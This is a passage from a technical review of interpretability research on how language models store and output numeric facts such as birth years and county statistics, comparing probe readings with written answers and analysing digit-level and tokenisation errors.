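The second experiment put up to eight questions and answers about other people or places before the final question. In one prompt, a question about the area of Sapporo followed several about other towns, with answers such as 131 and 135. These answers were irrelevant to Sapporo, but the model's answers leaned towards their average. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in the smaller models. Takagi and colleagues held the true value fixed, so the effect was not simply due to examples resembling the correct answer.

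With eight examples, Takagi and colleagues also read the internal estimate at the final question mark. It too shifted towards the average of the examples, most strongly around layer 20 in the Llama models. With the true value held constant, the estimate correlated with the model's answer, but less strongly than with the examples, and the gap was wider in the larger models. So irrelevant numbers can change a large model's estimate without changing its answer as much. Takagi and colleagues suggest that larger models retrieve the stored fact in a more complex way that a linear probe does not capture.

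Other work confirms that irrelevant numbers affect answers, though in different tasks. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) traced the effect through Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Misleadingly high and low numbers worked largely through the same internal connections, but these connections did not carry over reliably between base models and versions trained to follow instructions. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reduce the effect in seven models. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt seemed to help slightly, but the test had only five questions and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

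### The missing test

All these experiments intervene on the model, and an intervention can change an answer even if ordinary errors have another cause. Llama 2 can be made to answer 1929 for Popper, but it answers 1902 when left alone. If it dated a less famous philosopher to 1904 instead of 1902, it might have misplaced its internal estimate, fallen back on a typical date for the group, or written a digit wrong.

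A more direct test would leave the questions and hidden states unaltered and examine the model's own mistakes. Researchers would fit a probe to the true birth years of one set of people, then use it to read the internal estimate for others whose birth years the model gets wrong. They would check whether the estimate and the answer tend to err in the same direction, both too late or both too early.

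The true value has to be held fixed, because the errors could otherwise match for an uninteresting reason. Imprecise probes and uninformed guesses both err towards the average. Once the true year is fixed, the remaining differences in the estimates and answers are differences in their errors. If I is the internal estimate, A the answer and T the true year, the partial correlation is

r(I, A given T) = (r_IA − r_IT × r_AT) ÷ √((1 − r_IT²)(1 − r_AT²))

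A high correlation between the estimate and the answer is not enough to show that their errors are related. If the estimate had a correlation of 0.85 with the true year and the answer had a correlation of 0.95 with it, the estimate and the answer would have a correlation of about 0.81 even if their errors were unrelated. If their correlation were 0.88 instead, the partial correlation controlling for the true year would be 0.44, which would be substantial evidence that the errors are related.

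The probe should read the hidden state at the name, in a fairly early layer. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* reports that probes can recover the number a model is about to give before it writes any of it, so a reading taken just before the answer could match a wrong year whatever caused the mistake.

A positive result would still not rule out that the model is guessing from the person's group. For example, two people might both have been born in 1902, one in a profession whose members were mostly born around 1890 and the other in one whose members were mostly born around 1930. Group membership alone could push both the estimate and the answer too early for the first person and too late for the second. Comparing people from the same group would reduce this problem. Patching could then test whether a misplaced estimate causes the error. If it does,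 moving the estimate to the true value should correct some of the wrong answers.

No one seems to have published this test for unaltered questions about numeric attributes. Takagi and colleagues came closest by correlating the internal estimate with the answer while holding the true value fixed. But they did this only for prompts with eight examples, and the examples could have shifted the estimate and the answer separately. To rule this out, they would also have had to hold the average of the examples fixed, and even then the prompts would not have been ordinary questions.

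Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, collected probe readings and stated answers for the same counties and companies, which are the data needed for such a test. Their main analysis compares both the readings and the answers with the true values, but does not compare the errors in the readings with the errors in the answers.

In arithmetic, hidden states seem to go wrong along with the answer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trained one probe to predict the model's answers to addition problems and another to predict the correct answers. The first was right 98.8 percent of the time and the second 94.9 percent, and the paper concludes that when the model makes a mistake, its hidden state has drifted into the region of the wrong answer. Most of the mistakes were carrying errors that left the answer off by one. But an addition prompt contains both numbers to be added,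 so the same drift need not occur when a model recalls a birth year.

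## When the internal estimate and the stated answer differ

Buckmann and colleagues compared the accuracy of the model's written answers with that of their probe's estimates. The written answers were about as accurate as the probe, or better, for familiar statistics such as population, but the probe was often much more accurate for less familiar ones. A model's wrong number can therefore be further from the truth than an estimate drawn from its hidden states.

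### Statistics about counties and companies

Buckmann and colleagues used five public datasets in their study, which the Bank of England published as a working paper in October 2025. The largest has nine statistics for each of 3,142 US counties. The others cover 401 German districts, 374 UK districts, 244 regions of the European Union and 1,986 US companies. The regional figures are from 2019 and the company figures from 2022, both before the models' training data ended.

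The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and recorded the number it wrote next. They also fitted a ridge-regression probe to the hidden state at the last token of the same prompt. The main experiments used layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. They tested the probe only on counties in states left out of the fitting, so it could not succeed by learning a typical value for each state.

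The comparison between the probe and the written answers excluded places where the written answer was impossible, such as an unemployment rate above 50 percent. This should have favoured the written answers. The table shows how well each method ranked the places or companies, using rank correlations from an earlier version of the paper.

| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population (US counties) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
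| Unemployment rate (US counties) | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Personal income per head (US counties) | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue (US counties) | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people (US counties) | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Burglary rate (EU regions) | 0.62 | −0.43 |
| Total assets (US companies) | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Price-to-book ratio (US companies) | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The model gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones. For the other county statistics that the researchers plotted, its answers clustered on a few values, with many counties receiving the same number. Several values usually appeared within a state, so the model was not simply giving one number per state. The probe's estimates were spread smoothly but did not reproduce the exact figures.

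Clustering cannot explain the whole gap. If a model rounded its estimates to K equally common values, the rounding would multiply their rank correlation with the truth by about √(1 − 1/K²). With five values, the probe's score for overdue mortgages would fall only from 0.71 to 0.70, but the written answers scored 0.41. For clustering alone to lower the score that far, the model would have to give the same number for almost nine counties in ten. The written answers must also have put the counties in a worse order than the probe did.

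Larger models did better on both measures. Averaged over the county and company statistics, the probe's rank correlation was about 0.16 higher than that of the written answers for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the gap was wider for the two smaller models. The comparison may understate the probe's advantage for the 70B model, because its hidden states came from a heavily compressed copy while its written answers came from the full model.

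Buckmann and colleagues compared QwQ 32B, which reasons before answering, with Qwen 2.5 32B, the ordinary model its developers built it from. QwQ used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, while Qwen used 8. QwQ did much better on the three county statistics where Qwen was worst, but showed no consistent improvement overall. On most statistics, both models' answers were still less accurate than estimates from a probe on Qwen's hidden states.

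In its written reasoning, QwQ sometimes guessed a value from the average for a larger group. To estimate the share of overdue mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, it started from a national average, assumed New Jersey's rate was slightly higher, and considered raising the estimate further because of the county's economic problems. QwQ is far less capable than the reasoning models of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about how current models would do.

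### Exact recall and rough estimates

The results suggest that a model can produce a number either by recalling a figure it learned in connection with a name or by estimating one from what it associates with the place. County populations appear in encyclopaedias and census tables, so the model has had many chances to memorise them. Few texts give the share of overdue mortgages in a particular county, so the model usually has to estimate it.

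This would explain why written answers did best on population and why the model was more often exact about large counties, which texts mention more. It would also explain why the probe did better on obscure statistics. A probe can pick up broad traits that many counties share, such as wealth or remoteness, but would miss an exact figure stored separately for each county.

On this account, near misses occur when exact recall fails and the model's rough estimate happens to be close. If that estimate were no more precise than the best birth-year probe, which is typically off by about 15 years, only about one wrong answer in nine would be off by one or two years.

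If such small errors turned out to be much more common, they would need another explanation. The model's estimates might be more precise than the probe's, or the model might be miswriting digits or recalling real figures for something else.

A single process could also produce the pattern Buckmann and colleagues found. The model might assign probabilities to many possible values, with a sharp peak for facts it has seen often and a broad one for facts it has seen rarely. It would then give exact answers about large counties and rough ones about small ones without switching between methods.

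The two accounts' predictions differ most for facts that the model has learned moderately well. If the peak sharpens gradually, the model should be accurate to within a year or two on many facts. If exact recall either works or fails, errors should be either zero or as large as the rough estimate's error. Buckmann and colleagues report rank correlations, which cannot distinguish between these patterns.

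### Whether the probe learns the statistic from its training data

One objection to the probe results is that the probe, unlike the model, was trained on true values of the statistic. It could turn signs of poverty in the hidden states into fairly accurate estimates of overdue mortgages, just as a probe could turn country markers into latitudes. The knowledge of how poverty relates to overdue mortgages would then have come from the researchers' data, not from the model.

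Buckmann and colleagues tested how many true values the probe needs. With only 25 places or companies to learn from, it already outperformed the written answers on most statistics, by 5 points of rank correlation on average. A probe cannot learn much about individual counties from so few examples, but they could be enough to show that one broad trait, such as poverty, correlates with the statistic.

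In a stricter test, the researchers gave the probe no true values for the statistic it had to predict. They trained a small neural network on the other statistics in the same dataset, such as income and unemployment, and then applied it to mortgages. Its estimates were usually less accurate than the model's written answers. Training on the same statistic in other countries did not work well either. The hidden states therefore do not seem to encode every quantity on a common scale that a probe can learn from one statistic and apply to another.

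The researchers then added the model's written answers for the missing statistic to the training data, as if they were true. The resulting estimates were more accurate than those answers for almost every statistic, by an average of 7.2 points. This is possible if each answer combines information from the hidden state with an unrelated error. The network can learn to predict the part that comes from the hidden state, while the errors largely cancel out over many counties. The researchers also limited the training to keep the network from memorising individual errors.

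This is the best evidence against the objection, because no true mortgage figures went into the estimates. It also suggests that the model adds errors when it turns its internal information into a written number. If so, some wrong answers would be further from the true value than the internal estimate is.

However, the network's success does not show that the model has information about individual counties. If the model gave noisy answers for similar rural counties, the network could improve on them just by learning the average for rural counties.

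Other comparisons suggest that the hidden states contain information beyond the most obvious group, such as which state a county is in. Within most of the larger US states, the probe ranked counties better than the written answers did on every statistic except population. A probe fitted to figures for whole states and then used to predict county figures also beat the written answers on most statistics. Giving every county its state's value, a simple group guess, did worse on the US data than either the probe or the written answers. In Germany, the same kind of guess worked well for many statistics.

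The probe fitted to whole states did worse than random guessing on population. A probe that predicts population well for one kind of place may therefore not work for another, even though population is the statistic the model answers best.

The hidden states also helped to fill in missing figures. The researchers removed some of the values in each dataset and estimated them from the remaining statistics, with and without the hidden states. Adding the hidden states cut the average error for US counties by 14 percent, so they contain information about a county that the other available statistics do not. That information could still be that the county belongs to a finer group, such as university towns or retirement areas.

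### Correct answers that a model does not give

There is evidence that a model's hidden states can be used to identify the exact answer to questions about non-numerical facts, even when the model gives a wrong one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, trained a probe to predict from the hidden state whether an answer was correct, and measured how often the probe rated correct answers above incorrect ones.

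The probe did better than any of the scores computed from the model's output probabilities. Its relative advantage averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In one example, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma's output probabilities strongly favored BMW, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58, while the probe ranked Volvo Buses first.

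For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the correct answer to the list and used the probe to rate it. In 9 percent of all questions, the probe rated the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1 percent, the figure was 7.2 percent.

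This extreme case should be rare for years, because so few years are plausible. If a model spread its answers evenly over the twentieth century, it would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never giving 1902 in 1,000 attempts. A model could miss the correct year every time only if it was confident in other years. The extreme case is more likely for an unrounded population such as 173,026, which a model would hardly ever produce by chance.

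The same method could help explain near misses. Researchers could have a probe rate every year from 1890 to 1915 as Popper's birth year. A single high score for 1902 would suggest that the model stores the exact year, even if it wrote 1904. High scores for a run of neighbouring years would suggest graded knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues left out numeric questions, so their results do not show which pattern to expect.

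Newer models also fail to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding Wikipedia text, and as known if it could also answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall 25 to 33 percent. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

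Reasoning helped much more here than in the comparison of QwQ with Qwen, but both the models and the questions differ. Calderon and colleagues tested facts stated in Wikipedia, so a model can have an exact answer to recover. It may have no exact figure for an obscure county statistic, in which case reasoning can only improve the estimate. Similarly, reasoning might correct a model that has stored 1902 but says 1904, but if the model has only a rough idea of the date, reasoning is more likely to replace one approximate year with another.

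Part of the difficulty may lie in starting the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Because the first token also reveals part of the answer, they tested four models with both the correct start and an equally likely but incorrect start of the same type. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

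This method does not work well for years. If Llama 3 answers 1904 instead of 1902, its first token, 190, is already correct, so supplying that token changes nothing. If it answers 1957, supplying 190 guarantees an answer in the right decade, which would turn a large error into a near miss even if the model has no information about the person.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in a different paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the correct first token inside the model. In many wrong answers, they could read it from the middle layers, but another token scored higher at the end. Raising the correct token's score to a level typical of successful answers made it the highest-scoring token in most of these cases for most of the models, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Similarly, when the answer is a year, the hidden state could favour the correct decade without determining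 the last digit.

A model's internal estimate and stated answer are least likely to differ when it has learned a wrong figure and recalls it accurately. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that wrong answers based on learned associations arise through much the same internal steps as correct ones. The hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something it has learned, true or false. A probe might therefore detect no error when a model repeats an old census figure.

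### A different meaning of "near miss"

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, also studies near misses but defines them differently. The study covers 2,256 questions whose answers are countries, cities, languages or sports. A wrong answer counts as a near miss if the model picks the correct one from a list of four options in at least three of the list's four orderings.

This definition does not measure how close the wrong answer is to the truth. If the correct country is Argentina, answering Japan can be a near miss as easily as answering Chile. If the correct year is 1902, the definition would include a model that answers 1957 but picks 1902 from a list. It would exclude one that answers 1904 but cannot pick 1902 from a list of neighbouring years, even though 1904 is numerically a near miss.

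By Rana's definition, 52 to 60 percent of the wrong answers from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were near misses. For Llama 3.2 1B, it was 6 percent, about what random guessing would produce. A model can pick the right option without knowing the fact, for instance by guessing a person's country from their name.

Rana computed a typical hidden state for each answer by averaging a model's hidden states over all the questions to which it gave that answer. In a near miss, the typical state for the correct answer was usually the closest or second closest to the model's actual state. For other errors, its median rank was between fourth and eighth. Late in the network, shifting the hidden state in the direction from the wrong answer's typical state to the correct answer's fixed 83 to 97 percent of the wrong answers. Random shifts of the same size fixed only 2 to 4 percent.

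The correct answer can therefore be a close runner-up inside the model. If a model says 1904 when the correct year is 1902, then 1902 may be the runner-up, or the model may favour all the years around 1902 about equally. Rana's study cannot distinguish these cases because its answers have no numeric order. In that study, the output probabilities distinguished near misses from other errors about as well as the hidden states did, so seeing the runner-up did not require access to the model's internals.

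### Gaps that arise in giving the answer

Yuchi and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the larger of two numbers when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. For seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a probe identified the larger number more than 90 percent of the time, but the models' own answers were correct only 50 to 70 percent of the time.

Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, apparently because the second number was correct in the example they were given. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, Llama 2 always chose the first. Training the seven models on such comparisons raised their average accuracy from 57 to 92 percent. The compared numbers were in the prompt, so the result does not concern recalled dates or populations, but it does show that a model can have the relevant information and still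 follow a habit when it answers.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a similar pattern in a small Qwen model. They asked it whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered yes every time, although half did not. A probe on its hidden states distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. But the difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" scored 0.89 on the same measure. Requiring a higher output score for "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In a larger model, the probe had almost no advantage over the output scores.

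Their task had only two possible answers, but the same problem can arise with numbers. Suppose a model's most likely answer for the unemployment rate in each of two counties is 4 percent, but it assigns 6 percent a much higher probability for one county than for the other. It will write 4 percent for both. An average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, would show the difference without access to hidden states. Buckmann and colleagues compared their probe with the written answers and not with such averages, so some of its 16-point advantage may come from information already in the output probabilities.

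In the earlier experiment with number series, the average of a model's answers was about as accurate as a probe. If that were also true of recalled quantities, the model's internal estimate would be similar to the one in its output probabilities, and the model would lose accuracy when it settled on a single number. If the probe remained more accurate, the model would be failing to use some of its internal information even before it began to write.

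## Errors from writing a number digit by digit

A model can give a nearly correct number without having made a close estimate. Models write most numbers in several steps, starting with the digits that most affect the number's size, so if the first digits are right, mistakes in the later ones can change the value only by a limited amount. A model that represents the exact value can also write a digit wrong, and the result will sometimes look like a rough guess. If many near misses arise in these ways, they are weak evidence of how precisely the model represents dates and quantities.

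### How models split numbers

The steps in which a model writes a number depend on its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Early tokenisers used whichever strings were common in their training text as tokens. In GPT-3's tokeniser, for example, 710 could be a single token when 711 was not, as Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts*. Most developers have since adopted regular schemes for splitting numbers.

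| Scheme | Models | Tokens for 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| One digit at a time | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen | 1, 9, 6, 7 |
| Two digits at a time | The first OLMo | 19, 67 |
| Three digits at a time from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 | 196, 7 |

*Date Fragments* (2025), which examined how models divide up dates, reports the two-digit split. *IGC* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and confirmed that it groups digits in threes from the left, with any one or two remaining digits at the end. Two recent Claude models probably do the same, since this pattern fits the September 2026 token counts reported in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026).

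Punctuation changes how a tokeniser splits a number. A three-digit tokeniser divides 25712 into 257 and 12, but divides 25,712 into 25, a comma and 712. When Singh and Strouse added commas to long addition problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent.

### Why a correct start makes an answer close

Suppose the true year is 1967 and the model has correctly written 19. Any completion will be within 99 years of the truth, and in this case within 67. If the model chose the last two digits at random, it would miss by 28 years on average. But getting 19 right takes very little knowledge, because the model only has to recognise that the question is about someone who lived in modern times.

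Models that write three digits at a time can come much closer by luck. Once Llama 3 has written 196, a random last digit gives an average error of about three years. The answer is exactly right one time in ten and within two years of the truth half the time. Such a model would produce many near misses if it could predict only the decade.

A correct first token does not guarantee a close population figure, because the size also depends on how many digits follow. Akhisar has a population of 173,026. A model that writes 173 and then any three digits will be less than 0.6 percent off, but if it stops after 173, it will be wrong by a factor of about 1,000. For a town of 1,026 people, the first token is only the 1 before the comma, so wrong digits after it could nearly double the figure.

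Writing in steps does not prevent a model from expressing a coarse estimate. The probability of a year is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(1967) = P(196) × P(7, given 196)

A model that writes years digit by digit can represent any spread of probabilities over them, including a bell curve. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) uses this property to train models on approximate measurements. Errors arise only if the model chooses the early digits without properly accounting for the later ones.

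Some evidence from arithmetic suggests that models can choose a number's first digit before working out the rest. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) examined the hidden states of Gemma and Mistral as they wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum. Probes could read the first digit accurately but recovered the last less than 24 percent of the time, against 10 percent for random guessing. In Llama 3, which has to write all three digits as one token, the probes read every digit well. A model that writes dates one digit at a time might similarly choose the decade before it has worked out the year.

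But a model has some information about the whole number before it starts writing. When Llama 2 7B continued a series of numbers, the probes in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* identified the next number's order of magnitude more than 90 percent of the time. They also predicted how widely the model's answers would vary. Their squared error was 0.006 for the average of many answers and 0.015 for the single number the model wrote when it always chose the most likely token. The paper suggests that this single number is partly a by-product of writing one token at a time, which would make it harder to predict.

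Years at the edge of a decade can show whether near misses come from guessing the last digit. If Llama 3 gets the decade right but guesses the last digit, its errors will all be too late for a person born in 1970 and too early for a person born in 1979. A coarse estimate of the whole year should err in both directions, so 1969 would be a common wrong answer for 1970.

### Errors that follow the digits

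In arithmetic, a model's wrong answer often differs from the right one in a single digit, which may be in any place. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 problems that each involved adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. When the correct answer was 833, for example, the model was more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. In problems with four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of errors affected only one digit, and often not the last. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern when the problems were hard enough for it, with 15 numbers to add.

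When asked which of two numbers was larger, Llama 3 8B was right 94 percent of the time if the numbers differed only in the units digit, 97 percent if they differed only in the tens digit and 92 percent if they differed only in the hundreds digit. If the model compared the numbers' sizes, pairs that differed in the hundreds digit should have been the easiest.

All the sums were below 1,000, so Llama 3 wrote each answer as a single token, and the errors cannot come from writing one digit after another. The model must have confused the digits earlier, so digit-like errors in dates may not come from the final writing step either.

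Singh and Strouse found errors that depended more directly on tokens. When the sum of two long numbers had more digits than either of them, GPT-3.5 was right only 8 percent of the time if the numbers were written without commas. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The likely cause is that the answer's tokens no longer lined up with those of the numbers being added, a problem that doesn't arise in recalling a birth year. In the remaining problems, almost every error was in the last digit of a token, which was off by one. The same error in the first token of 1967 would change 196 to 195 or 197, making the year wrong by exactly ten.

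### A circular code for each digit

Levy and Geva argue that models make these errors because they represent each digit separately. To test this, they fitted probes that place a digit t on a circle, at the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

On this circle, 9 is next to 0, as it is when counting. The researchers fitted one such probe for each digit to the hidden states for 1,800 numbers up to 2,000, and tested the probes on 200 others. For comparison, they rewrote the numbers in other bases and also tried to read the whole number from one large circle. The table shows how often the probes recovered the entire number, averaged over all but the earliest layers.

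| Code | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in base 10 | 91% | 92% |
| Digits in base 5 | 67% | 72% |
| Digits in base 9 | 7% | 8% |
| Whole number on one circle | under 1% | under 1% |

The base-10 code appears in Llama 3 even though that model has a separate token for each number below 1,000. The same probes also recovered up to 69 percent of numbers spelled out as words in that model, such as "twenty-two", although Levy and Geva had not used spelled-out numbers to fit the probes.

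The probes' failure to read whole numbers rules out a precise linear or circular code for the whole value that these probes could read, but the model could still have a rough one. Ten digits on a circle are 36 degrees apart, while 2,000 numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart. A probe that was always 5 degrees off would read every digit correctly, but on the circle of 2,000 numbers it would miss by about 28.

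Levy and Geva then gave Llama 3 prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, moved one digit of the first number to the opposite side of its circle, which changes that digit by 5. If the model used the code, changing the tens digit of 375 should make it answer 325.

Changing a digit in the model's circular code gave exactly the intended answer 10 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the digit. The answer was close, with less than one unit of error in the changed digit, 47 to 50 percent of the time. Changing the number along a linear scale gave the exact result less than 1 percent of the time. The circular code therefore affects the answer, but about half of the changes did not work even approximately. Levy and Geva also had to amplify the changes 19-fold, and they acknowledge that the model may represent numbers in other ways.

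A model's hidden state can contain information about the correct digit even when the model writes a wrong one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tested this on a set of three-digit additions, half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong. Circular probes could read both the first digit the model was about to write and the first digit of the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time. Linear probes failed to read the digit the model was about to write. Probes on an early layer could read the numbers to be added but not their sum, so the probes on later layers were probably not doing the addition. The paper suggests that the hidden state contains partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the model doesn't fully use.

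### A preference for small digits

When a model is unsure of a digit, its general preferences can decide the matter. The preference for small digits that Shao, Lu and Yang describe in *Benford's Curse* takes its name from Benford's law, which says that in many collections of real figures the first digit is d with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30 percent of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Shao and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a large collection of training text. They then measured which digits each neuron in the models' feed-forward layers promotes. The neurons' combined promotion of each digit had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit's frequency in the text.

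To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers switched off the 0.01 percent that most favoured the digit 1. On one task, this cut the share of 1s in Llama 2 7B's output from 16 to 11 percent. Across four models and four tasks, it corrected between 0.2 and 5 percent of all answers, but it also made some correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. The models do favour the digit 1, but this preference seems to account for few of their errors.

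If the preference for small digits extends to recalled dates, models would replace 1967 with 1961 or 1962 more often than with 1968 or 1969. However, Benford's law itself predicts almost no imbalance by the fourth digit of a number. For the decade digit, models may instead favor larger digits, since web text probably mentions the 1990s more often than the 1910s.

### The ten-year test

A coarse estimate and a digit slip would produce different wrong answers for someone born in 1967. The table shows how often each answer would occur for every 100 times the model says 1967, assuming that the coarse estimate's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 or 15 years.

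| Answer | Error in years | Wrong digits | Spread of 5 years | Spread of 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 2 | 1 | 92 | 99 |
| 1961 | 6 | 1 | 49 | 92 |
| 1958 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 84 |
| 1957 | 10 | 1 | 14 | 80 |
| 1956 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 76 |
| 1997 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

If the correct year is 1967 and the model has only a coarse estimate of it, the model will write 1965 or 1969 more often than 1957 or 1977, although the difference is small if the estimate has a spread of 15 years. If the model miswrites one digit, the distance from the correct year doesn't matter. It could write 1957, 1961 or 1997, but not 1956 or 1958, because those require two wrong digits.

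Slips in the decade digit should therefore be easiest to detect among errors of about 10 years. Researchers would count the answers that are off by exactly 10 years and divide by the average of the counts for 9 and 11 years. With a coarse estimate, larger errors become steadily less common, so the ratio should be close to 1. It is 1.00 for a spread of 15 years and 0.94 for a spread of 5. Slips in the decade digit would raise it well above 1. If 50 of 1,000 answers were slips of exactly 10 years and the rest came from an estimate with a spread of 15 years, about 90 answers would be off by 10 years and about 40 each by 9 and 11. The ratio would be about 2.2.

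True years ending in 0 or 9 would have to be left out, because swapping 0 and 9 in the last place gives a nine-year error from a single digit and would make the comparison less clear. If the model tends to guess round years, it will also make ten-year errors for people born in round years, which is a reason to drop years ending in 5 as well.

The test cannot detect slips in the last digit, because they look much like the errors of a coarse estimate. An excess of ten-year errors also would not show that the error arose while the model was writing the date, since the model could have confused the decade internally. No study of recalled dates appears to have published this comparison.

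### Birth years in the Japanese calendar

The same date can have different digits in different calendars. Japan's traditional calendar, the *wareki*, counts years from the start of each imperial era, so 1967 is Showa 42. If models read birth years from a timeline and then converted them to the calendar the question required, they should be almost as accurate in either calendar, provided they could do the conversion.

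Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* They asked 11 models for the birth years of 1,200 Japanese people, 300 from each of four eras between 1868 and 2019. Seven of the models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and five open models built mainly for Japanese) could convert a given year between the Japanese and Western calendars almost perfectly. Yet every model recalled birth years less accurately in the Japanese calendar than in the Western one, and the English-centred models did very badly.

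This counts against the idea that the model simply reads a year from a timeline and converts it, but there are other explanations. In the conversion test, the prompt gave the year. To answer a question about a person, the model had to recall the year and convert it without writing it down in between, and it may be unable to combine two steps that it can do separately. The Japanese-centred models also failed some questions because they answered with a Western year despite three examples in the Japanese calendar, especially for people born recently.

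Sasaki and colleagues also suggest that models see too few Japanese-calendar dates in training, but they could check this for only one model. Across the four eras, its accuracy correlated at 0.94 with how much more often Western years appeared in its training text than Japanese ones. Four eras is a small sample, and the positive correlation seems to conflict with the explanation, under which accuracy should fall as Western dates become more dominant. Japanese-centred models gave correct Japanese-calendar answers only when the person's name was written in Japanese script.

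All the Japanese-centred models gave Japanese-calendar answers in the right era and within three years of the truth more than three times as often as they gave exact answers. Sasaki and colleagues think that the models may recall the year roughly, or that small shifts may occur during conversion. But a model that got the era right and picked the year at random would be within three years six to seven times as often as it was exactly right, so a mixture of exact recall and guessing could produce the same result.

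The models also sometimes gave the right year in one calendar but not the other. When some of the Japanese-centred models gave the right year in the Japanese calendar, they also gave the right Western year more than 80 percent of the time, but others did so only about 50 percent of the time. In a few of the mismatches, the correct answer may have been a lucky guess. The rest suggest that a model can learn the same birth year separately in two written forms, which would be unnecessary if it used a shared timeline.

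Comparing errors about the same person in the two calendars could provide a sharper test. A model that writes one digit at a time and gets only the last digit of 1967 wrong will give a year from 1960 to 1969. If it gets only the last digit of Showa 42 wrong, it will give a year from Showa 40 to 49, which is 1965 to 1974. Its errors would tend to be too early in the Western calendar and too late in the Japanese one. If the errors came from a misplaced internal estimate, they would go in the same direction in both.

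### From arithmetic to recalled facts

Most of the evidence for digit errors comes from arithmetic, and there is good reason not to apply it directly to recall. Written addition works on one column at a time, so a mistake in one column tends to leave the others intact. A model that recalls a birth year has usually seen the complete year next to the person's name, and does not build it from the digits of other numbers. The closest evidence from recall is that answers under patching tend to settle on particular years, which suggests that the model also favors some whole numerals over others.

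Models can represent a number both as a string of digits and as a value. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Distance on a roughly logarithmic scale accounted for about 61 percent of the variation in the ratings, the number of digits that would have to change accounted for about 21 percent, and the two together accounted for 73 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers could also fit separate linear probes for the two kinds of distance.

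The digit code can mislead a model about a number's size. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two test tubes, one at 685 parts per million and one at 791, was closer to a required concentration of 785. On such questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the number with more matching digits 37 percent of the time, although it was much further away. Llama 3.1 70B did so 11 percent of the time and GPT-4o 0.02 percent, so more capable models may rarely make this mistake.

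Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe how one hidden state can hold both codes in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They approximate the hidden state for a number a between 0 and 99 as

h(a) ≈ c·a + Σ [u_T cos(2πa/T) + v_T sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where c, u_T and v_T are directions in the hidden state. The first term is a straight scale of size. The others are circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and the circle for 10 gives the last digit.

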